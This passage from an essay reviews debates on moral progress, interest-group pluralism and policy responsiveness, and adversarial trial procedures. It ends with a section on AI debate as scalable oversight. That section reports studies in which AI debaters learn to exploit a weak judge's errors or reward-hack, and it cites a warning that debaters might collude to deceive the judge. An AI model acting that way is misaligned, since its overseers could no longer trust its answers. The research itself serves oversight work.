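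Huemer thinks people can grasp some moral truths by reason, much as they grasp mathematical truths. Bias and upbringing distort everyone's judgment, but some people judge slightly better than their neighbours. These reformers are less biased, so they tend to argue better, and they also tend to have more influence. For example, a talented writer who favours tolerance of homosexuality will sway more people than a steelworker who opposes it. Few people can depart far from their society's values, so progress is gradual. John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, and later generations extended it.

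English law on gay men changed in short steps. Parliament legalised private sex between men over 21 in 1967, lowered their age of consent to match everyone else's in 2001, and allowed same-sex couples to marry from 2014. But a bargain between campaigners and reluctant politicians would also produce short steps. Rehren and Blunden's doubts about causal stories like Tam's also apply to Huemer's reformers.

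Huemer supposes that moral facts do not cause anything, which raises the further puzzle of how an injustice could explain its own abolition. He answers that moral facts make abolition predictable. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, a seriously unjust practice will probably come to seem unjust, and people tend to abolish practices that seem seriously unjust to them. He adds that mathematical facts don't cause anything either, yet people know many of them.

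Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, accepts that values have improved but thinks Huemer explains the improvement poorly. A social scientist could propose that trade between countries leads their people to think better of each other, and then check whether it does. Huemer's explanation depends instead on an ability to detect facts that have no effect on anyone. Such an ability is hard to understand, and rival theories can do without it. Leffler directs this objection only at facts of that kind. If the badness of slavery consists in something that can affect people, such as the suffering it causes, that badness could well help explain the improvement.

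Homosexuality is a good test of the argument because Huemer does not include it among the nine trends in his summary of the evidence. He also says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. But by his own account the ancient Greeks tended to accept homosexuality, while in the Middle Ages sodomy was a capital offence. Opinion on this issue has therefore not moved steadily in one direction, although the Greeks are an imperfect counterexample because the relationships they approved of were often between men and adolescent boys.

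### Self-interest and empathy

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) denies that values would drift apart if there were no moral truths. Most people dislike being bullied or exploited, so they push for equal treatment when they can. Anthropologists have found no nomadic foragers who let one grown man give orders to another. Hierarchy returned with farming, because large, militarised societies destroyed or absorbed their smaller neighbours. Modern liberalism is therefore partly a return to older norms, and in Cofnas's view people wanted it for the same selfish reasons as before.

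Self-interest best explains why majorities demand rights for themselves. Cofnas adds three forces to explain why they extend rights to others. People tend to empathise with those they meet often. One group's victory inspires the next group to make its own demands, a process close to the one Railton describes. And as governments get better at preventing violence, people become more sensitive to it and object to cruelty that their ancestors would have watched for entertainment.

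The heterosexual majority had little to gain from repealing laws against gay sex, so empathy is the more promising explanation. Gay people are born into families of every class and party, including lawmakers' families. Once they began to come out, many of their opponents discovered they already knew and loved someone gay. Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, announced in 2013 that he supported same-sex marriage because his son had come out to him as gay. That year Pew asked Americans who had come to support same-sex marriage why they had changed their minds, and about a third mentioned knowing someone gay. For some of them, acceptance may have come first, since people come out more readily to those who seem likely to accept them.

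A realist can reply that empathy is a way of noticing moral truths. Cofnas answers that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and cooperate with people who might return the favour, whether or not it revealed any moral truth. Portman's change of mind fits this explanation quite well, because he changed his position for the sake of his own child and not for the many other gay people who had asked for the same right.

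However, contact also corrects factual mistakes. Many people once believed that homosexuality was a mental illness, as American psychiatrists officially did until 1973, or that gay men were a danger to children. Someone with a gay son or colleague has good evidence against these beliefs, whatever evolutionary process made them care enough to consider it. Cofnas's explanation may therefore defeat an argument for mind-independent moral truth without showing that the change in opinion was unjustified. If tracking moral truth does not require that truth to be mind-independent, empathy may be a useful guide to which moral claims are justified.

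Cofnas also asks why, if groups win rights by recognising a moral truth, they so often fail to apply it to others. The American revolutionaries declared that all men were created equal but kept their slaves. He infers that they were simply pursuing their own interests, as were the slaves who later claimed equality. Huemer has a fair answer about the revolutionaries, since he expects even reformers to see only a little further than their society. But this makes his theory harder to test, because both the liberal and the illiberal parts of a reformer's views then fit it.

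The rise in disapproval during the AIDS panic is easier to explain without moral truth. Cofnas discusses the theory of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell that people become less willing to include outsiders whom they associate with disease, violence or competition for resources. Many Britons in the mid-1980s associated gay men with a deadly infection. Cofnas objects that the theory can't explain the oppression of women, because men never regarded them as a dangerous outside group, but that objection doesn't apply here.

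### Countries that influence each other

Huemer's argument from coincidence assumes that societies changed more or less independently. If a hundred people solve a sum separately and get the same answer, the answer is probably right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they copied from each other.

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster builds a reply on this point. As Cofnas summarises it, countries that trade and share information come to share values through social conformity, and they also share formative experiences such as the world wars. Hopster thinks it is partly an accident that the global culture they conform to is currently liberal. Cofnas disagrees, because he thinks people in every society have their own reasons to want liberal treatment. Hopster also suggests that moral reasoning often consists of removing inconsistencies, such as granting a right to one group and denying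 it to a similar one. This can spread a value from one issue to the next, which makes Huemer's trends less independent than they look.

The legal record on homosexuality gives Hopster a good deal of support. Romania repealed its ban in 2001 while seeking to join the European Union, and Cyprus did so in 1998 after losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights. Britain had imposed many of the bans on its colonies, so those were not independent judgments either. A former colony that repeals one, as Saint Lucia effectively did through a court ruling, may be discarding a foreign rule as well as following a foreign trend.

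Outside pressure can also fail. In 2023 Uganda introduced the death penalty for what it called "aggravated homosexuality", and the World Bank stopped new lending to the country. In June 2025 the bank said it would resume lending, although the law was still in force. Politicians in several African countries have defended such laws as resistance to Western interference. Outside pressure therefore seems to explain part of both the repeal of bans and their defence, and a repeal made to please lenders or allies is weak evidence that people have come to see the ban as unjust.

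### Moral facts made of interests or well-being

*A debunking explanation for moral progress* treats self-interest as a process that does not track moral truth. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, points out that this depends on what moral truths are. He agrees that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument for Robust Moral Realism, on which moral facts are a special kind of fact independent of what anyone wants. But on Enlightened Self-Interest Realism, a view that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, moral facts are facts about how people can best achieve their own ends. If that view is correct, people who move towards liberal values because these serve their long-term interests are moving towards the moral truth.

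Philosophers in this tradition have several explanations of why liberal values serve people's interests. David Gauthier argues that people who compete for scarce goods do best under terms that everyone could freely accept, and that nobody will accept terms that treat them unfairly. Arvan's own theory is that prudent people don't know what their later lives will be like, so they should avoid gambling on rules that might turn out badly for them. A parent who might one day have a gay child, for instance, has a selfish reason to oppose a law that would imprison that child. Arvan claims that such theories make predictions about how societies liberalise, which the historical record could confirm or refute.

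However, persecuting a small minority can be quite safe. Oppressed majorities eventually revolt, which gives their rulers a selfish reason to treat them better, but gay Ugandans are too few to threaten anyone. A politician may even gain votes throughout his career by attacking them. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from illiberal systems all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone. Most people will think that persecution is wrong even when the persecutor never suffers for it, and a theory that makes this doubtful is missing something important.

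*How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (Luco 2019) avoids this problem by taking moral facts to be natural facts about what impartially promotes well-being among people who have to live together, since natural facts of this kind can have effects. A law against gay sex exposes people to prison and blackmail and deters them from seeking medical help. This harm gives them a reason to organise and a true account of the law's effects to give to others. If their campaign succeeds because of that harm, the fact that made the law wrong also helped to end it.

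Arvan replies that facts about well-being are only descriptive, and that Luco still has to explain why anyone ought to promote well-being impartially. He thinks Luco must appeal either to the special moral facts that Cofnas has made unnecessary or to self-interest. This is a gap in the theory, but a historian can test the causal claim without filling it. If Luco is right, then among movements with equal leverage, those that oppose more harmful norms should do better. Nigerian law surely harms gay people as much as British law did before 1967, yet the movement in Nigeria has achieved far less, so harm alone can't be enough for a movement to succeed. Harm might still affect the outcome where people are free to describe it.

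### Values that moved apart

All these replies accept Huemer's first premise, that values have converged. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that on the whole countries had grown further apart in their values. The gap widened most on values of tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The publisher's summary, *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, reports that countries within the same region grew more alike.

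One part of the study combined seven questions on what it called emancipative values. Six asked whether homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, prostitution and suicide are justifiable, and the seventh asked how important it is for children to be obedient. According to a mailing-list summary of *Worldwide divergence of values*, support for these values rose steadily in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, and stayed roughly stable elsewhere. Wealth does not fully explain the difference. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* reports that income per person grew by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but that acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada.

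Countries can diverge in this sense even if they are all becoming more liberal. If average acceptance rises from 3 to 8 in one country and from 2 to 4 in another, both have liberalised, yet the gap between them has grown from 1 point to 4. Huemer can say that some societies are just moving more slowly. The seven questions also fit his definition of liberalism only loosely. Someone can believe in the equality and dignity of every person and still think suicide is never justifiable, so disagreement about suicide hardly counts against Huemer. Homosexuality fits the definition much better, since bans on it coerce people who have harmed nobody.

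Jackson and Medvedev's study covers only about forty years, whereas Huemer's trend is supposed to span centuries. Their findings don't cast doubt on the fact that slavery is now illegal everywhere and most countries let women vote. But they do count against Huemer's claim that the trend affects virtually every country, at least on the issues where Western opinion has changed most in recent decades.

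### Arguments that gain ground

In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), Pontus Strimling and colleagues tried to explain why American opinion moves in a liberal direction, and why it moved so fast on gay rights. They built on the finding that liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Arguments about harm and fairness can therefore persuade both groups. In their model, the position with more of these arguments behind it should gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and a larger advantage should make it gain support faster.

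They compared these predictions with 44 years of American polling on dozens of moral issues, after asking a separate group of people which kinds of argument supported each position. The predictions closely matched the polling. Same-sex marriage had a large advantage because its supporters could point to couples whom the law treated unfairly, while many of its opponents relied on religious authority or on the idea that gay sex is unnatural. Both liberals and conservatives became more accepting, though conservatives started from a lower level.

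This is better evidence for tracking than convergence itself, because it ties success to what a claim says rather than to who makes it. It also partly avoids the circularity problem, since people can judge whether a position has fairness arguments behind it without knowing which side is winning. But the kind of argument behind a position doesn't show how good the argument is. Hungary's government defends its restrictions as protecting children, which is a bad harm argument if Pride marches don't harm children. The study also covers only the United States, and because it is observational, something else, such as sympathetic characters on television, may have made the same positions popular. And Republicans have turned against same-sex marriage since 2022 although the arguments for it are as good as before, which suggests that party loyalty can sometimes outweigh them.

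### How far each pattern supports realism

Huemer's inference works like the earlier calculation for winning claims, but the ratio now compares the pattern's probability if realism is true with its probability if realism is false.

Suppose a reader is 50% confident in moral realism and thinks convergence had a 60% chance of occurring if realism is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Seeing convergence should then raise their confidence in realism to 75%. If Cofnas and Hopster persuade them that convergence had a 50% chance even without moral truths, their confidence should rise only to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the replies can weaken the argument.

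The recent reversals are small compared with the change since 1981, and Huemer can attribute them to returning bias. But if fear of disease and party loyalty can lower acceptance, then the absence of fear and a different party line could also have raised it, and those are the kind of causes his opponents proposed.

Divergence between societies is a bigger problem for the view that these changes track moral truth. Huemer's comparison with science implies that societies should come to agree once they have encountered the relevant theories and evidence. People in Hong Kong have access to much the same arguments about homosexuality as Canadians, yet the gap between their attitudes has widened. This is somewhat less likely if both societies are gradually recognising the same truth than if each is responding to its own region, religion and politics.

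Local influence does not explain why large changes of opinion on homosexuality since 1981 have mostly been toward acceptance. The best explanation is probably a mixture of contact with gay people and arguments about harm and fairness. Both depend on gay people being able to speak openly. Where homosexuality is punishable by prison, people rarely meet anyone they know to be gay and rarely hear the case against the ban. Low acceptance in those countries is therefore weak evidence of how people there would respond to the arguments if they could discuss them openly.

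## Lobbying in Washington and the balance of interest groups

Many people came to accept gay neighbours and relatives without gaining anything themselves. An old idea in American political thought is that policies can be fair without such changes of heart. If enough groups compete for influence, each may stop the others from taking too much, even if all are selfish. Federal lobbying is a good place to look for this balance because political scientists have compared what different groups wanted from Washington with what they got.

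### From Madison to the pluralists

In Federalist No. 10 (1787), an essay urging Americans to ratify the Constitution, James Madison argued that a large republic would contain so many factions that no single one could easily dominate. By factions he meant groups of any size, including majorities, whose shared interest or passion sets them against other people's rights or the common good. He feared them, but thought that abolishing them would mean abolishing liberty. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page note in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that one policy he feared was inflationary paper money, which would help indebted farmers at the expense of the merchants who had lent to them. The farmers might have called this relief rather than tyranny, so people could disagree about whether even Madison's own example was unjust.

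In *The Process of Government* (1908), Arthur Bentley treated the struggle between groups as central to politics. David Truman later argued that officials must also consider people who have not organised, because these "potential groups" might form and punish anyone who disregarded their interests. This is close to Railton's idea of dormant unrest, except that the prospect of trouble is enough to influence officials. Robert Dahl studied city politics in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded that many different interests had a say there. Political scientists call this view pluralism. Its optimistic version predicts that the struggle between groups will roughly meet ordinary citizens' wants or needs.

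### Why waste provokes resistance

The economist Gary Becker turned the idea into a mathematical model in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). In the model, groups spend resources on political pressure, and the balance of pressure determines who pays taxes and who receives subsidies. Taxes usually discourage some useful work or trade, and subsidies usually encourage some production that isn't worth its cost. Because of this waste, or deadweight cost, taxpayers lose more than recipients gain. When deadweight costs rise, recipients therefore have less reason to apply pressure, and taxpayers have more.

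A much simpler contest than Becker's shows the effect. Suppose a policy would cost taxpayers L dollars and bring ten firms a gain of G dollars, and its chance of passing equals the firms' share of all the money that the two sides spend on lobbying. Each side keeps spending until another dollar would bring back less than a dollar in expected benefit. The two sides then spend in proportion to their stakes, and

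chance of passing = G ÷ (G + L)

Each policy in this table would cost taxpayers $1 million.

| Firms gain | Firms spend | Taxpayers spend | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | 20% |
| $800,000 | about $198,000 | about $247,000 | 44% |
| $1,500,000 | $360,000 | $240,000 | 60% |

The last policy might be a harbour that is worth more than it costs. Selfish pressure favours useful projects and works against wasteful ones. Becker uses this to reconcile the view that governments correct market failures with the view that they favour the powerful. But the effect is weak in this example. The middle policy wastes $200,000 and still passes 44% of the time, and the two sides together spend about $444,000 fighting over it. If the firms' lobbying were twice as effective per dollar, the policy's chance of passing would rise to 62%.

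### A million people who lose a dollar

The calculation treats the taxpayers as one person. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large, scattered groups often fail to act together even when their combined losses would be large. Suppose the middle policy costs a million people one dollar each and gives ten firms $80,000 each. If $5,000 of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, a firm that pays the whole $5,000 gets back $8,000 on average. A taxpayer who spends $5,000 to stop the policy saves at most one dollar, and would save the same dollar if someone else stopped it.

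Large groups sometimes organise, and they can do so by offering benefits only to members or by compelling people to join. People also have more reason to act when each has a lot at stake, as black residents of Montgomery did, and disruption can give them leverage without much money. But Olson's argument is still a serious problem for Truman, because officials have little to fear from potential groups that are unlikely to form.

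Becker's model allows for this, since its outcome also depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure. His result about waste holds only when other things are equal. If the losers can't organise at all, even a very wasteful policy may meet no resistance.

### When everyone votes by interest

In an election, each vote counts the same no matter how much the voter stands to gain or lose. This weakness is different from Olson's problem, which elections might seem to solve because a million taxpayers have a million votes.

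Suppose a town of 100 voters is deciding whether to build a road. Each of its 40 shopkeepers and 35 commuters would gain $100, while each of the 25 people living along the route would lose $1,000. If everyone votes in their own interest, the road wins 75 to 25, although the winners gain $7,500 in total and the losers lose $25,000. In any yes-or-no vote of this kind, the majority's interest wins however small its gain and however large the minority's loss, so the merit of a claim makes no difference.

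Pressure would do better if the residents could afford it, since the earlier formula gives the road only a 23% chance of being built. But if they could raise only $300 between them, the other side's best choice would be to spend $1,200, and the road's chance would be 80%.

Madison hoped that majorities would keep shifting, so that nobody would always lose. Suppose the town votes on four such roads, and a different 25 people lose each time. Each person gains $100 three times and loses $1,000 once, ending up $700 worse off. This is more equal than having the same group lose every time, but everyone would be better off under a rule against such roads. A little impartiality would also help. If 26 of the 75 winners voted against the first road because of what it would do to the residents, it would lose by 51 to 49.

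### What 1,779 policy questions show

Gilens and Page tested pluralism against rival theories using 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy that national surveys asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution (their "average citizens") and people at the 90th percentile (their "economic elites"). They also measured how many powerful interest groups supported or opposed the proposal, and how strongly, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

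Average citizens' support for a policy predicted its adoption when analyzed alone, but barely predicted it once the analysis also included the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups.

| Whose position | Estimated effect on its own | Estimated effect with all three included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

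In the combined estimates, a policy change had an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance when four in five did. The chance stayed at about 30% across a similar range of support among average citizens. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and organised business have substantial independent influence, while average citizens have little or none.

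Their findings about interest groups bear most directly on pluralism. Groups' support for a change was almost unrelated to average citizens' support (a correlation of 0.04). When one business group took a position, another opposed it less than 5% of the time. A typical business group was about as influential as a typical mass-membership group, such as a union, but about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute. Olson would expect roughly this imbalance, although Bashir (2015) points out that part of it comes from Gilens's decision to add ten industries to a published list of powerful groups.

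The study has limits. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, which is comfortable but far below the incomes of the very rich. The three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Groups may also choose to lobby where they expect to win, which would make them look more influential than they are.

### The dispute over average citizens

Average and affluent citizens usually want the same things, so it is hard to separate their influence. The correlation between the two groups' support for policies is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors. Bashir used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's method could easily report near-zero influence for average citizens even if they had more than half as much influence as the affluent.

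Gilens reran the simulation and found a serious flaw. Bashir had kept only the 5% or so of his simulated datasets whose simple correlations resembled the real ones, which made a near-zero estimate much more likely. Without that step and another that shrank the estimates, fewer than 1% of the simulations produced a near-zero estimate.

Bashir also made a simpler observation, which holds up better, that average and affluent citizens were on opposite sides of only 185 questions and average citizens got their way on 47% of them. This near-even split is weaker evidence against domination by the affluent than it appears, because average citizens were more often defending the status quo and only about a third of all proposed changes were adopted. If neither group had any influence, average citizens should have won more than half of these disputes. Their 47% may reflect a slight advantage for the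 affluent, though 185 questions are too few to be sure.

In 2015 the political scientist Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if officials represented the middle class and ignored the affluent, because the two groups tend to like the same policies most. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this result came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 policy outcomes in more than two decades. Even so, people who get what they want only because a stronger group also wants it can lose it when that group changes its mind.

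In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) makes a deeper criticism of Gilens's earlier work. Gilens had tried to separate the groups' influence by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears in the combined data. An example with four invented policies shows how this happens.

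| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The affluent like policies A and B more than the poor do, and C and D less. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support among the poor has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. Across all four policies, support among the poor seems to make no difference, because the average chance of adoption is 40% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of them are in favour.

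In the real data, Gilens had estimated an effect of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns accounted for the higher passage rate of policies the affluent like more, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. But this doesn't show that officials listen to the poor. In the invented table, support among the affluent predicts every outcome perfectly, so officials might be ignoring the poor entirely. Enns accepts this, and in further simulations his corrected methods showed influence for both groups even when only one had any.

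Gilens and Page used a different method, which included all 1,779 policies and corrected for errors that the groups' survey answers share. Enns finds that the results depend heavily on the estimate of these errors, which he thinks is too high. He concludes that the data can't show which income group officials respond to. He also lists several studies that found similar responsiveness across income groups, including one by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports that Branham told a conference of opinion researchers that the most dramatic claims were probably wrong.

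In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned Enns about the new article. Gelman doubted that it changes the political conclusions much, since policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns replied that this isn't clearly an advantage. In his example from 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. A higher chance of passing the cut would hardly have pleased the other 83% of the affluent. The two agree that these surveys provide little information about the very rich, who may have much more influence.

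The evidence therefore doesn't show that average citizens have no influence, or that they have as much as the affluent. The findings on interest groups are more secure. When Enns treated the public as a whole, public opinion and interest groups both predicted policy, with effects of similar size. But the groups' positions had little relation to what the public wanted, so the evidence gives optimistic pluralism little support even if ordinary voters have influence.

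### When balanced conflict is fair

Competing groups can protect each other's interests if everyone affected can organise and each side's leverage reflects how much it has at stake. Chinese workers in California and would-be immigrants in 1924 had a great deal at stake but no vote. When such people are missing from the contest, others have to give their interests weight voluntarily, which requires some impartiality.

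It also matters whether the decision-maker is impartial. In court, opposing advocates argue before a judge who is supposed to have no stake in the case, but politicians need money and votes from the groups that lobby them. Edmundson (2015), in *Roll Over, De Tocqueville*, quotes John Rawls's warning that when private contributions finance parties and elections, dominant interests keep the reforms that justice requires from getting a proper hearing.

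Even a perfectly balanced contest would at best favour efficiency, which is different from justice. Suppose a city must put a landfill next to either a rich suburb or a poor one. The rich residents would pay up to $2 million to avoid it, and the poor residents up to $500,000, because they can't afford more. By the earlier formula, the landfill has an 80% chance of going next to the poor suburb. Putting it there is efficient when measured in dollars, even if it would harm residents' health equally in either place.

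Efficiency also doesn't depend on who deserves to pay or be paid. Taking $1,010 from a poor family to give a rich one $1,000 wastes $10, while taking $1,200 from the rich family to give the poor one $1,000 wastes $200. If both families have equal leverage, the first transfer should meet less resistance. Becker and Mulligan, in *Accounting for the Growth of Government*, include more efficient taxes among the causes of bigger government, but such taxes can fund unjust programmes as easily as just ones.

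Buying off opponents can also help a just reform pass while rewarding the wrong people, as when Parliament compensated slave owners but not the slaves.

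## Courtroom adversaries and debating AI systems

Lawyers press their clients' interests as openly as lobbyists do, yet courts in Britain and the United States rely on them to bring out the truth. This is reasonable because an impartial judge or jury has to hear both sides before deciding, and each side can inspect and challenge the other's evidence. In a legislature or a street protest, a group with enough leverage can win without an impartial hearing or any challenge to its evidence. If conflict between partisans favours justified claims anywhere, it should do so in court.

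Courtroom methods are also easier to test than social movements. Researchers can stage a dispute with a known answer and see whether the judges find it, which avoids the circularity problem. Recently they have used AI systems as the advocates.

### When rivals reveal what they know

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can depend on parties who may withhold facts but can't fake them. Suppose a factory's waste has made between 0 and 10 residents ill, and the company has a study that proves how many. The judge will set damages according to the number she believes. If she knows about the study, she can assume the number is 10 unless the company produces it. The company will then produce the study if the number is lower, so she learns the truth without hearing from the residents.

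A more credulous judge might assume a middling 5 if she hears nothing. The company will then produce the study only when the number is below 5, so she will underestimate the harm whenever it is higher. But if the residents also have the study, they will produce it whenever the number is above 5. One side then gains from revealing the number unless it is 5, which the judge already assumes, so even a credulous judge gets the right answer.

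This works only if both parties have the proof and their interests are sufficiently opposed. If only the company has the study and the judge doesn't know it exists, the residents' lawyer has nothing to show her. Opponents can also both benefit from leaving a fact out. When an employer and a union of men argue about a family wage, neither gains by pointing out that many women have children to support.

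### Paying someone to look

Milgrom and Roberts assume that somebody already has the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered who will look for it. They argued that when pay depends on the ruling, two partisans will search more thoroughly than one neutral investigator, because evidence for one side can cancel out evidence for the other.

For example, suppose a tenant and a landlord in a dispute each have a 40% chance, independently, of having strong evidence, and finding out costs $1,000 for each party. The court rules for a party only if that party alone has strong evidence, and otherwise leaves things as they are. Suppose the court pays one investigator $5,000 if her evidence leads to a ruling for either party. Once she finds strong evidence for the tenant, she has earned her fee. She stops there, because investigating the landlord's side would cost her another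 $1,000 and might lose her the fee. Paying her when things stay as they are wouldn't help, because she could earn that money without searching.

Suppose each party has a lawyer who earns $5,000 by winning. If both search, each wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6) and earns $1,200 on average, which is more than the $1,000 cost of searching. So both search, and the court sees everything.

| Who searches | Share of cases the court gets wrong |
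|---|---|
| One investigator, paid for a ruling either way | 16% |
| A lawyer for each party | 0% |
| The landlord's lawyer only | 40% |

The investigator misleads the court in the 16% of cases where both parties have strong evidence. The court does much worse if the tenant can't afford a lawyer, because it then goes wrong every time the tenant has strong evidence. The advantage of advocates therefore depends on both sides being able to pay for one. It also shrinks if the landlord can hide documents, or if the judge mistakes weak evidence for strong.

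*Partisan Advocates*, a later article on the same problem, finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents even when the contract can also reward the information they provide. However, these models concern people motivated by pay, and a conscientious investigator on a salary might look into both sides anyway.

### Experiments with adversarial trials

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began testing such claims in the laboratory. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had 104 law students investigate a fictional stabbing by buying facts at rising prices. They told some students to win for their client and others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled what share of the facts favoured each side.

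The partisans worked harder only when the evidence was against their client. When just a quarter of the facts favoured their client, they bought about 26 on average, while the neutral students bought about 20. They then presented almost nothing that hurt their client. The table gives the share of facts that favoured side A.

| Who presented the evidence | Facts found | Facts presented |
|---|---|---|
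| Two neutral lawyers | 25% | 25% |
| Two partisans | 25% | about 36% |
| A partisan for A and a neutral lawyer | 25% | about 33% |
| Two partisans | 50% | about 50% |
| A partisan for A and a neutral lawyer | 50% | 60% |
| A partisan for A and a neutral lawyer | 75% | 88% |

Partisans mainly made the weaker case look stronger. They did not give the judge more facts overall, since every arrangement produced about 18 to 20 different ones. Making the weaker case look stronger is useful if the first facts to turn up are unrepresentative, but if they are representative, the judge sees a closer contest than there really is. An unpopular claim therefore gets a better hearing whether or not it is justified.

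Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review*, describe an experiment by Thibaut and Walker that comes closer to testing the quality of decisions. Half the participants first read about cases in which conduct like the defendant's had usually been unlawful. Everyone then heard the same 50 facts, half for each side, from either one presenter or two opposing ones. The earlier cases influenced verdicts more when there was only one presenter. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what partisans tell them but accept a neutral presenter's account less critically. Opposition seems to protect against one kind of bias, though the evidence was evenly split, so there was no correct verdict to find. Whoever spoke last also had more influence.

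Other experiments in the series measured only how fair people thought the procedure was. Students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversary system, as did students who did not yet know which side they would be on. People in the dispute were more satisfied with two lawyers, a lawyer on their side and the freedom to choose that lawyer. These results do not show that verdicts became more accurate. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversary system delivers depend heavily on the outcome, while their views of the inquisitorial system, in which the judge leads the inquiry, do not. Some of the adversary system's popularity may therefore come from satisfaction with winning.

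Diamond and Zeisel mainly object that the experiments sometimes compared the adversary system with a parody of European courts. In real European courts, lawyers for both sides propose evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. The experiments therefore support having someone argue for each side, which both systems do, but they provide little evidence about which real system is better.

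Advocates can also persuade themselves. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, had people play prosecutor or defence counsel and then asked them to predict the court's ruling. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had played, even though they expected a substantial reward for accuracy. An activist's sincere confidence in a cause may likewise come partly from having argued for it.

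### AI debates before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human or a weaker AI judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments in 2024, debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the relevant text. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

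Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on politically divisive claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to judge whether the claims were true. Some sessions had two AI debaters, while others had a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on little-known scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half their judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

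| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. A single adviser was riskier, because about half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when the adviser argued for a false one. Hearing the other side seems to protect people from confident bad advice, but judges in Carro and colleagues' study were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate, on questions where guessing would be wrong half the time.

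When Carro and colleagues grouped their judges and let them vote, with more weight for confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other before voting did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges were less reliable, although Rahman and colleagues found that those with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, better than people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion between AI judges could also spread mistakes. On panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, correct minorities gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time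 and mistaken ones adopted it 27.8% of the time, so agreement is more informative when the judges don't all share the same weaknesses.

Developers can also use the verdicts to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained this way did less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. However, Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which debaters trained with a weak AI judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier results in which debate did better than three other forms of oversight, although all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might collaborate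 to deceive the judge, leaving no debater with a reason to expose the lie.

### Debates about values

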